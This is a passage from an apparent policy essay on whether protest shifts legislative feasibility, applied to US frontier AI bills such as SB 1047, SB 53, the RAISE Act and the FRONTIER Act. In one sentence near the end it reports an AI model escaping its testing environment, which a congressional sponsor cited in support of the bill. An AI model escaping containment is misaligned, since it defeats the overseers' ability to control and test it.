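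This is unusually good evidence that protest can change what legislators do. But the calculation assumes that rain mattered only through its effect on attendance. If sunny rallies also made better television, some of the effect came from the coverage. Rain also falls on whole regions at once, so there are fewer independent comparisons than counties. And the Tea Party had a major party ready to take up its demands, which campaigners for AI rules don't have. We also can't tell from the votes whether members of Congress learned something about their voters or simply feared losing their seats.

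Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examines Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972. Nonviolent protests, especially those that police or vigilantes attacked, moved news coverage and speeches in Congress towards civil rights. Democratic presidential candidates' vote share was 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points higher in counties near nonviolent protests. When protesters started the violence, newspapers and politicians focused more on crime and control. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King, to estimate that violent protests moved white voters 1.5 to 7.9 points towards the Republicans in that year's presidential election.

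Wasow's work is good evidence for the framing route because it traces how the language of protest reached Congress. It also bears on the surge of attention to crime in the 1960s, whose main cause Baumgartner and colleagues could not identify. On Wasow's account, violence at protests helped drive that surge, which helped people who wanted tougher policing. Protest can therefore make a measure more feasible even if the protesters would strongly oppose it.

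His estimates are uncertain. The one for nonviolent protest relies on comparing similar counties, which might have differed in ways he couldn't measure. The one for violent protest ranges from a shift of 1.5 points, which would matter only in a close election, to 7.9 points, which would decide most elections.

### Null results and backlash

Famous movements are a biased sample, because a protest that changed nothing is less likely to become famous. In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons (2024) studied 14 movements from 2017 to 2022, including ones on gun control, immigration and the environment. The protests set off a lot of online activity, but only the Black Lives Matter protests after George Floyd's murder clearly changed political attitudes and votes. For the rest, the estimated effects were close to zero and precise enough to rule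 out large ones. If all we know about a new AI protest movement is that it has begun, we should probably expect it to have little effect on attitudes and votes too.

British studies of disruptive protest have found more effect on attention than on opinion. In 2023, the group Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National, the country's biggest horse race. Rogers, Özden and colleagues found that the treatment of animals became significantly more salient to the public, but their other results were mixed. Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn’t lead to a loss* used YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each, taken before, during and after road and oil terminal blockades by Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion. The researchers did not find the backlash that many commentators had predicted.

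Before-and-after surveys can be biased in a way that a larger sample won't fix. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic of *Protest movements*, a review of this research, argued that people who have seen a protest may give the answers they think researchers want. Comparing them with people who haven't seen it doesn't help, because seeing the protest produces the bias. The critic also pointed out that some studies will find significant effects by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, about fifty out of a thousand studies of something that has no effect would do so.

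*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* deals with some of this through a randomized trial. Researchers collected every mainstream British news article on disruptive environmental protests over two years and sampled 100, favoring those with more readers. They showed each article to about 26 people and compared these 2,573 readers with 649 people who had read nothing. Salience rose again, and the other effects were mixed but mostly favorable to the cause. However, people who have just read about an environmental protest will naturally have the environment in mind when asked about important issues. The trial does not show whether this lasts until an election.

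Protest sometimes provokes backlash, particularly against the protesters themselves. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported a series of experiments in which extreme actions, such as blocking highways and damaging property, reduced support for a movement because observers identified less with the people in it. The dilemma is that these actions also attract the most attention.

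### Radical flanks

A movement usually contains several groups, and an action that hurts one might help another. The radical flank effect is the change that radical groups or demands cause in support for more moderate ones. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who introduced the term in the 1980s, found that outside donations to moderate civil rights organizations grew during the 1960s as radical groups became more prominent. Donors may have wanted to strengthen people they could work with, but donations might have grown anyway, and there is no comparison case to rule that out.

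Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested the effect in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one on animal rights and the other on climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The researchers kept the description of the moderate group the same but varied how radical the other group was.

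Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, so people found it easier to identify with them. But a radical *agenda* did not have this effect. Most groups that call for an AI pause or ban make an ambitious demand but use peaceful, legal tactics, so the experiments give them little reason to think that the demand alone will make an audit law look moderate.

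In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory. They surveyed the same people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. Exposure to the protest wasn't randomized, though, and people who follow climate news might have become more aware of both groups.

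The benefit seems to disappear when radical groups use violence. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns against governments or for territorial independence, and found that simultaneous armed struggles did not help them on average. The armed struggles were also associated with lower participation in the nonviolent campaigns, which made success less likely.

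### From public attitudes to politicians' expectations

Even a reliable effect on public attitudes may leave politicians' expectations unchanged. The politicians in Broockman and Skovron's survey underestimated support for background checks on gun sales by 36 points, so a protest that raised support by two points might not have changed their estimates. A large march could also show politicians how much support already exists without changing public opinion. A researcher who polled only the public would then conclude that the march had failed.

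Public support is also only one factor in whether a bill passes. A legislator has to consider what her colleagues and party leaders will do, whether the governor or president will sign the bill, and how much money its opponents will spend. If a committee chair refuses to schedule a vote on an audit bill, the legislator may be right to give it no chance, whether public support is 70% or 75%.

A few studies have looked at politicians directly. In one of them, *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave had Belgian politicians watch fictional television news reports of a demonstration and varied the protesters' characteristics. Large and united protests did most to change how important the politicians thought the issue was, what position they took, and what they said they would do about it. This supports the salience route among the people who matter most for perceived feasibility.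 But the experiment measured what the politicians themselves wanted and intended to do, and a politician can decide to support a bill she still expects to fail.

There is weaker evidence from real campaigning in CAST's *How the People’s Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026). Local groups across the UK have been showing a 50-minute film on climate change and nature loss, and campaigners have asked members of Parliament to sign a call for a televised national briefing. CAST found that each earlier screening in a constituency went with 17% higher odds that its MP would sign in a given week. Five screenings therefore go with odds about 2.2 times as high, since

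1.17⁵ ≈ 2.19.

If an MP would otherwise have had a 1% chance of signing that week, this makes it about 2.2%. Places with many screenings probably also have well-organized residents and MPs who already sympathize, so some of the association would exist without the film. Still, signing is public, and in Granovetter's threshold model each signature could make the next easier to obtain.

The public's expectations matter as well, because people who think protest is useless tend not to try it. *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reports that 83% of people in Britain say people should be free to protest about whatever matters to them, but 73% think protest seldom or never achieves anything. The researchers randomly assigned about 3,500 adults to read one of five arguments for protest rights or an unrelated text. All five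 arguments improved attitudes, and three made people say they were more willing to act. Only one, which gave examples of protests that had worked, increased the share who clicked through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP, and it did so by just two percentage points.

### Which AI harms mobilize people

Social Change Lab said in its Manifund funding application, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that there was virtually no empirical research on mobilizing people about AI. It also warned that messages that work in an experiment may not work in a real campaign.

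Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should talk less about human extinction and more about harms that people can picture in their own lives. They reason that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with information they can't connect to their own experience. To test this, they surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

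Each respondent answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. On average, a respondent saw each message a little over three times. Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages well because it forces people to choose between them. But it has no control group that saw no message, so it can't show whether any message, whatever its rank, makes people more likely to act. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups also suggest caution about the top-ranked message. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the risk of losing them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

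Social Change Lab's own experiment comes closer to measuring mobilization. The group randomly assigned 3,467 people among 11 arguments about AI and described the results in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*. Arguments about environmental damage increased people's willingness to act the most. Job losses ranked much lower, even though people mention them most often without prompting, and extinction came last again. Anger was more closely associated with action than fear or anxiety was.

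The two results on jobs conflict less than they seem to. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test an environmental message, the theme that did best in Social Change Lab's study. They also asked what was compelling, while Social Change Lab asked about willingness to act. A person can find the threat to jobs compelling without knowing what to do about it, whereas someone who opposes a data center can press the local council to refuse its permit. The poor result for extinction is more robust, since it appeared under both methods.

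Campaigns about water or jobs may not lead to safety rules for frontier AI. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will create demand for broader regulation. But someone angry about a data center's water use could get everything she wants from a water permit that requires no audits of the models inside. If Kingdon is right, politicians under pressure will choose a proposal that is ready and fits the complaint. Advocates of an audit law would therefore have to explain how audits address the complaint before politicians come under pressure.

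Politicizing AI could also reduce participation. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, who could sign real petitions on Change.org. Respondents showed limited knowledge and widespread pessimism about AI's economic effects. According to the paper's subtitle, politicizing AI reduces its potential to mobilize people. Campaigners may then have to choose between a party's help and the supporters who dislike that party.

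### Forty-three disputes over AI

Contestation involves more than messages, and how it unfolds depends on the target's response. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) analyzed 43 disputes, from lawsuits over benefit cuts to protests by Google's employees. They gathered 87 candidates by searching the AI Incident Database for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and adding cases from news coverage and two earlier academic collections. They kept cases in which identifiable people had taken concrete action and made specific demands of an identifiable target, and stopped adding cases when new ones revealed nothing new about how such disputes work.

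They sorted the outcomes into four levels:

1. Individual: someone harmed by a system gets money or a corrected decision.
2. System: the organization repairs or withdraws the system.
3. Structural: laws, policies or wider practices change.
4. Minimal or unresolved: little or nothing changes.

A dispute can reach several levels at once or in a different order. Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots, restricted minors' access to its chats before any of the families suing it had won a case.

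Targets usually fought back. They denied responsibility, as when Air Canada claimed that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. They denied or played down the harm, disputed people's right to challenge them, and defended the system as better than the alternatives. Some used trade secrets or confidentiality agreements to keep information from their critics, or made small concessions and delayed the rest. In Idaho, people whose disability benefits had been cut by a formula won a settlement in 2017, but the state had not fully carried it out by 2026.

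Institutions conceded fastest when the harm was obvious, the person responsible was clear and an easy alternative was available. In 2020, the British government used an algorithm to grade students who couldn't sit their exams because of the pandemic. Prime Minister Boris Johnson called the system "robust" and "dependable", but after protests the government switched to teachers' assessments, which was easy because they already existed. This resembles Kingdon's point about having a proposal ready, and suggests that campaigners can make a concession more feasible by preparing the alternative themselves.

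The case closest to frontier AI regulation is the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Pi and colleagues class it as unresolved. The harms it warned about lay mostly in the future, and its demand threatened the whole industry's commercial plans. They found the same two features in Google employees' campaign against Project Nimbus, a contract with the Israeli government that includes a clause barring Google from withdrawing. An earlier employee protest had ended the company's work on Project Maven, a US military program, where no such clause prevented withdrawal.

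Pi and colleagues chose cases for variety and relied on public sources, so the share that succeeded can't be used to estimate how often contestation succeeds in general. They also identify five factors that interact, such as coalitions and enforcement powers, and 43 cases are too few to separate their effects. Most of the disputes concerned systems already in use, whereas a legislator considering limits on models that don't exist yet can't point to a student or patient those models have wronged.

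### Bold demands or small wins

People who want stricter AI rules disagree about how much to ask for. Some think campaigners should demand what they believe is necessary, however unrealistic it sounds, because this widens the range of options others will consider. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, takes this view in *Overton window shift amnesia*. She remembers how unpopular same-sex marriage was in 2000, and argues that people forget such changes because they assume they always held their present opinions. She says that three years before she wrote the piece, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was nearly impossible and that extinction was too weird for politicians. She replies that the former senator Mitt Romney has since called extinction risk from AI an urgent national priority, and that Americans now rank AI danger above abortion or guns.

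Elmore is right that confident judgements about what is politically possible can go out of date quickly, but her examples don't show that bold demands caused the change. AI systems became far more capable over the same three years, which would have worried people even if nobody had asked for a pause. The protests were also small. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that a London march in early 2026, the largest AI protest in the UK up to then, had about 300 people at its peak. The priority people give AI may also have risen very recently, since Trippenbach and colleagues found in June 2025 that people in five countries ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.

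Supporters of bold demands also have a historical precedent. *Go Mobilize*, a study of what AI campaigners could learn from protests against genetically modified crops, credits those protests with a de facto moratorium in Europe in the late 1990s, won against powerful corporate opponents and without a clear disaster to prompt it. This shows that a far-reaching halt can become feasible without a catastrophe. But it is one case, chosen because it succeeded, and the same crops spread across the United States. European governments also had little reason to worry that a rival would gain military power from a crop they refused to approve.

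The other side argues that extreme demands discredit the people who make them. A congressional aide with only a few minutes to assess a proposal may judge it by whether its supporters seem credible, and might reject an audit bill because she associates it with people who want to shut the industry down. On this view, it is better to win something small, use it to build support and institutions, and then ask for a little more. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists several results of working inside government, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Act.

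These achievements are greater than anything an AI protest has achieved so far. It is unclear how much insiders would have achieved without the public alarm that followed ChatGPT and the pause letter. Small wins can also be reversed. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and no organized group of voters punished him for it. If public opinion follows Wlezien's thermostat model, a modest law could also reduce demand for a stronger one.

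Experiments on radical flanks don't clearly show whether radical demands help or hurt moderates. Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics helped moderates but a radical agenda did not, which is evidence against the theory that a bold demand makes smaller ones look reasonable. Nor did the radical agenda hurt the moderates, contrary to the theory that radical demands discredit them. Participants could see that the two groups were separate, however. An aide who can't tell a group that wants a ban from one that wants audits may judge them together, so moderates have reason to make the difference obvious. This would be harder for a single organization that demands a ban in public and offers to settle for audits in private.

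Pi and colleagues lean towards smaller steps when the harm is still in the future and the demand threatens a target's core interests. They suggest that campaigners first collect evidence and win procedural rights, for example through freedom of information requests. This advice is sensible, but it is based on a few disputes in which large demands failed, and smaller demands might have failed too.

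All of the flank experiments used members of the public, while the dispute is largely about what legislators and their staff think. Researchers could test the effect on legislative staff by showing a random half of them a serious proposal to ban frontier development, then asking all of them to estimate the chance that a particular audit bill passes. Those who saw the proposal should give the bill better odds if bold demands widen the range of acceptable options, and worse odds if bold demands discredit the whole cause.

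## Did contestation change what US legislatures would pass on frontier AI?

Nobody has run that experiment on legislative staff, but American legislatures have argued over frontier AI since 2024, and the resulting drafts, votes and vetoes give some idea of what politicians would accept at each point. State legislators have tried to impose safety duties on AI developers, while Congress has mainly argued over whether a federal law should override those duties.

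### SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and at least $100 million to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Before training such a model, a developer would have to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down completely, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *California's SB 1047 AI safety law awaits Gov. Newsom approval* (2024). AGORA's database entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, also lists annual audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, and a new regulatory board. The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

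The law firm Pillsbury (2024) put the maximum fine at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For the cheapest model the bill covered, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million.

Supporters of California's SB 1047 included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the youth group Encode Justice and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Some pressure also came from inside the industry. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opens with a letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies warned of risks as serious as human extinction.

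OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California", according to Linklaters' *A delicate balance*. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, partly because it relied on technical standards that did not yet exist. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

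The state Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1. Over the summer, Wiener dropped a planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. These concessions weakened the bill but did not win over its opponents, and more senators voted against it the second time. The final votes in August were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the page *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

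Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. An override required two thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill's supporters had enough votes in the Senate but were six short in the Assembly, and California's legislature had not overridden a governor for more than forty years. The legislature could therefore pass the bill, but enacting it over Newsom's veto was not feasible.

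In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialized ones might be equally dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Michigan Public (2024) reported that he also worried about burdening the state's leading AI companies as they competed in a global race. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

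### What passed afterwards

Newsom's first objection was that a law aimed at the largest models gives the public false security. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, which is open to the same objection. It too applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The two bills differed more in how much they demanded of those developers.

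New York went through a similar process in 2025. In June, the legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

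| Duty in SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act after amendment | Developments in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Kept | Kept | The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would add federal minimum requirements |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Weakened to 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Kept | The FRONTIER Act would send reports to the Commerce Department |
| Annual outside audits | Dropped | Dropped | Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, and the FRONTIER Act would too |
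| Ability to shut a model down | Dropped | Absent | The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model |
| No release if the risk is unreasonable | Dropped | Dropped | No direct successor in SB 315 or the FRONTIER Act |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Kept | Absent | The June draft of the FRONTIER Act had it, but the July bill does not |
| Fines of 10%, then 30%, of computing cost | Weakened to $1 million per violation | Weakened to $1 million, then $3 million | The FRONTIER Act would allow $1 million per violation per day |

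Only milder rules passed in the first two years. Audit requirements are the best evidence of a later change. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) finds that it is the only one of the California, New York and Illinois laws to require third-party audits. By July, sponsors of the federal bill were listing SB 315 among the state laws they wanted to displace.

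Two other California proposals dealt with who would check AI developers. SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private organizations certify developers. Certification would have been voluntary and given developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, from Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state and meet standards of conduct. Neither was law when the 2025 session ended. They addressed a real gap, because requiring developers to hire auditors achieves little if nobody checks the auditors. The FRONTIER Act takes up the idea of approved private inspectors but makes inspection compulsory for the largest developers and offers no protection from lawsuits in return.

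One reading of this sequence is that SB 1047 made SB 53 possible. Wiener learned from SB 1047's defeat which duties the governor and companies would not accept, and legislators had already spent months getting used to the rest, a process Kingdon called softening up. Another reading is that SB 1047 made SB 53 look moderate by contrast. Both predict that a weaker bill passes after a stronger one fails, so we cannot tell from the order of events which is right.

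### Two states that retreated

State legislators have also become less willing to regulate, at least for a time. In Utah, the Republican representative Doug Fiefia sponsored HB 286, a bill with the same computing and revenue thresholds and 15-day reporting deadline as SB 53. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026, the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). HB 286 then died in the Senate.

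The people who called the bill "unfixable" were judging its drafting, but also announcing that they would oppose any version. It is hard to find another reason why a bill with unanimous committee support failed so quickly in a chamber run by its sponsor's party. The fight does not appear to have hurt Fiefia politically. He beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

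Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that mainly concerned discrimination, not catastrophic risk. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and the state replaced the law in May 2026 before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the new version relies on notices to the public, and that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complains that it removes important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits can't fully explain the change, because Governor Jared Polis had reservations about the original law when he signed it and legislators had already delayed it once.

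### From a ten-year moratorium to a federal floor

In May 2025, the US House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Forty state attorneys general had objected, and seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to remove it. A compromise to shorten it to five years collapsed in the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to strike the moratorium.

That margin exaggerates how unpopular preemption was. Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to strike it once the compromise had collapsed. Nobody knows how many senators would have kept it in a secret ballot, which would be a better measure. Still, supporters tried to attach preemption to a defense bill later that year and failed again.

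President Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It did not deter Hochul, who signed the RAISE Act days later. On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law already displaces some conflicting state AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, argued throughout that neither a president nor an agency can abolish state laws on its own authority.

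On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft compromise called the Great American AI Act, which combined federal safety duties with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Trahan's office as saying that the California, New York and Illinois safety laws would be "federalized". The office's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) compared the plan to the Clean Air Act because state attorneys general would help enforce it. But the Clean Air Act also lets states set stricter limits on factories than the federal ones, and the draft would not have let states set stricter rules on AI development.

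Trahan faced opposition from her own side. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, was already running ads in Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. WBUR's *Rep. Lori Trahan is working across the aisle on AI regulation* (2026) reports that she was on the radio the day after the release, answering critics from her own party and advocacy groups. On June 16, a group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote to oppose the three-year freeze.

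The sponsors took comments for seven weeks, then introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. It narrowed preemption to three subjects, and the consumer group Public Knowledge then supported it, according to a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces. After Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, Trahan announced on November 19 that the bill would switch to floor preemption.

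| Proposal | State rules it would displace | For how long | Stricter state rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most regulation of AI | Ten years | Blocked |
| Draft of June 2026 | Laws specifically on AI development | Three years | Blocked |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Permanently | Blocked |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Rules less protective than the federal ones | No expiry announced | Survive |

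The July revision was only a partial concession, since it covered fewer laws but had no expiry date. ARI pointed out that preemption would start immediately, while the market for private inspectors would take years to develop. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, warned that if a court struck down the bill's transparency duties, perhaps as compelled speech, the preemption clause could remain in force with nothing to replace the state laws it had displaced.

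Floor preemption solves both problems but creates a new one, because someone has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a state requires incident reports within a day but no audits, and the federal law requires audits but allows a week for reports. A court that compares the laws as a whole might reach a different answer from one that compares them duty by duty. Trahan had released only an outline by late November, so the wording was still unsettled.

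### How demanding the federal bill is

The July bill would require more of large developers than any of the state laws, and it had Republican sponsors. It divides developers into three levels, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on its capabilities and risks. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual compliance audit. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and over $10 billion in spending must hire a licensed independent verification organization with access to its unredacted records.

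These inspectors would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. This verification duty goes further than a compliance audit, which only checks whether a company kept its own promises. An inspector could find that a company had kept all of them and still left the risk too high.

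An inspector who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the company asked for one. But no other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, so the Secretary could block federal action by declining to act.

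In 2024, critics of SB 1047 attacked, among other duties, a requirement that developers be able to shut down their own models. By 2026, three House Republicans were sponsoring a bill that would let a cabinet member order a suspension. This suggests that at least some politicians came to see more demanding measures as realistic. A vote would be stronger evidence, because introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill still in committee in September, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

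Trahan is preparing a stronger version that would expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. In June, the two had written in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that such a law could last only "if it's written by both parties".

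### Explaining the changes

The simplest explanation for the move to floor preemption is that Democrats won the House. Trahan announced the move sixteen days after the election, when she no longer needed a Republican partner to get a hearing for her bill in the next House. The voters who elected that majority may have cared about AI, but a Democratic majority elected on other issues would have given her the same opportunity.

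Party control of Congress can't explain the July revision, because Republicans controlled both chambers before and after it. Complaints from advocacy groups, Democrats and state lawmakers fit the timing much better, and Trahan's office attributed the narrower preemption clause to stakeholder feedback. We still can't tell whose complaints mattered, because "stakeholder feedback" could mean that advertisements worried a member of Congress, that her colleagues refused to sign on, or that a lawyer noticed a mistake.

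Party control doesn't fully explain the state laws either. California, New York and Illinois all had Democratic governors and legislatures when they passed their laws, which suggests that Democratic control helped. But Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed a bill that California's Democratic legislature had passed by a wide margin.

State officials had reasons to fight preemption whatever their voters thought of AI. An attorney general, for example, loses power if Congress displaces the laws she enforces. The 2025 moratorium also threatened laws on children's safety and fake videos, which were much better known than SB 1047. The 99 to 1 vote is therefore good evidence that senators thought defending the moratorium was unwise, but poor evidence that they felt public pressure over frontier AI. The vote does show that organized opposition could defeat an industry priority, which may have made state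 legislators less afraid to pass new laws.

Expert advice is a more plausible explanation in California. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and two others to advise on frontier AI policy. Li had publicly opposed the bill. In its 2025 report, the group favored transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which appear in SB 53. It also favored assessments by outside experts, but legislators dropped audits from SB 53 months after the report came out. Expert advice might therefore explain why some duties passed, but not why legislators dropped audits.

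Company support could be part of that explanation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before the final vote, and the other large companies opposed it less fiercely than they had opposed SB 1047. Legislators who wanted a signature had good reason to choose duties that companies would accept, especially as many companies already published safety policies. Those duties therefore probably changed companies' conduct less than SB 1047 would have. But Connecticut's SB 5 showed that company consent isn't always necessary. When Trahan's office promoted the FRONTIER Act, it quoted praise from nine organizations, and the trade group CCIA was not among them.

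A few signs suggest that contestation influenced legislation directly. Rep. Whitesides's office says a bill to monitor self-improving AI systems is a direct response to "Pacing the Frontier", a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. The signers wanted the government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. The bill would have a federal standards agency track that development. The statement thus helped produce a bill, but a much milder one than its signers might have hoped for. The statement is also an imperfect example of public contestation, because company heads signed it along with their staff.

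In a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, one of the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsors, linked the bill to an AI model's escape from its testing environment that week. The incident may have won the bill some support, but it can't have been the source of the bill's main duties, which were already in the June draft.

Representatives Ro Khanna and Scott Peters were among the eight Democrats who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. Two years later, Peters was an original sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, and Khanna was co-sponsoring a bill to ban superintelligence. Peters may have preferred federal to state regulation all along. That explanation fits Khanna less well, since the ban goes far beyond anything in SB 1047. But AI systems had become much more capable in those two years, and public opinion had also changed, so we can't tell from his record whether he was responding to the technology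 or to voters.

Without regular surveys of what legislators expected to pass, researchers have to infer those expectations from the bills introduced. But a legislator can introduce a bill she expects to fail or withhold one she thinks would pass.

### What politicians expected to pass

A few politicians said publicly what they thought was possible. In September 2026, the Republican senator John Kennedy said that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the weeks after them too (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). He made an exception for his own bill, which would have required a kill switch controlled by companies. He planned to ask for unanimous consent, which any senator can block. His forecast was about the calendar and his colleagues, and he did not claim that broader rules would be bad or unworkable.

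The election made politicians more ambitious, but it did not make observers confident that a law would pass. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith 2026) describes a December 1 panel with Fiefia, Butler and CCIA's president, Matt Schruers. Fiefia had no confidence that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within twelve months, and Butler did not expect the president to sign one by then. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted that it would be comprehensive. The three disagree about what Congress ought to do, so their shared doubt is unlikely to be wishful thinking.

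They were more optimistic about particular measures. Fiefia said public support for mandatory audits seemed strong, and that Utah's lawmakers were working out how to require them without enlarging the government or letting companies choose friendly auditors. Schruers first wanted to know what an audit would measure and against which standards. Members of Congress had made a similar complaint about SB 1047. Two years of argument had evidently made audits more politically acceptable, but had not settled how to do them.

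### The president's veto

Any bill that reaches the president before January 2029 will need Donald Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that AI bills must therefore be modest, since the administration wants light regulation. Cato also favors light regulation, but the number of votes needed to override a veto supports Londono's argument.

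Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so a united Democratic party would still need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. It would normally need four Republican senators just to get a bill to the president, because ending debate in the Senate requires 60 votes.

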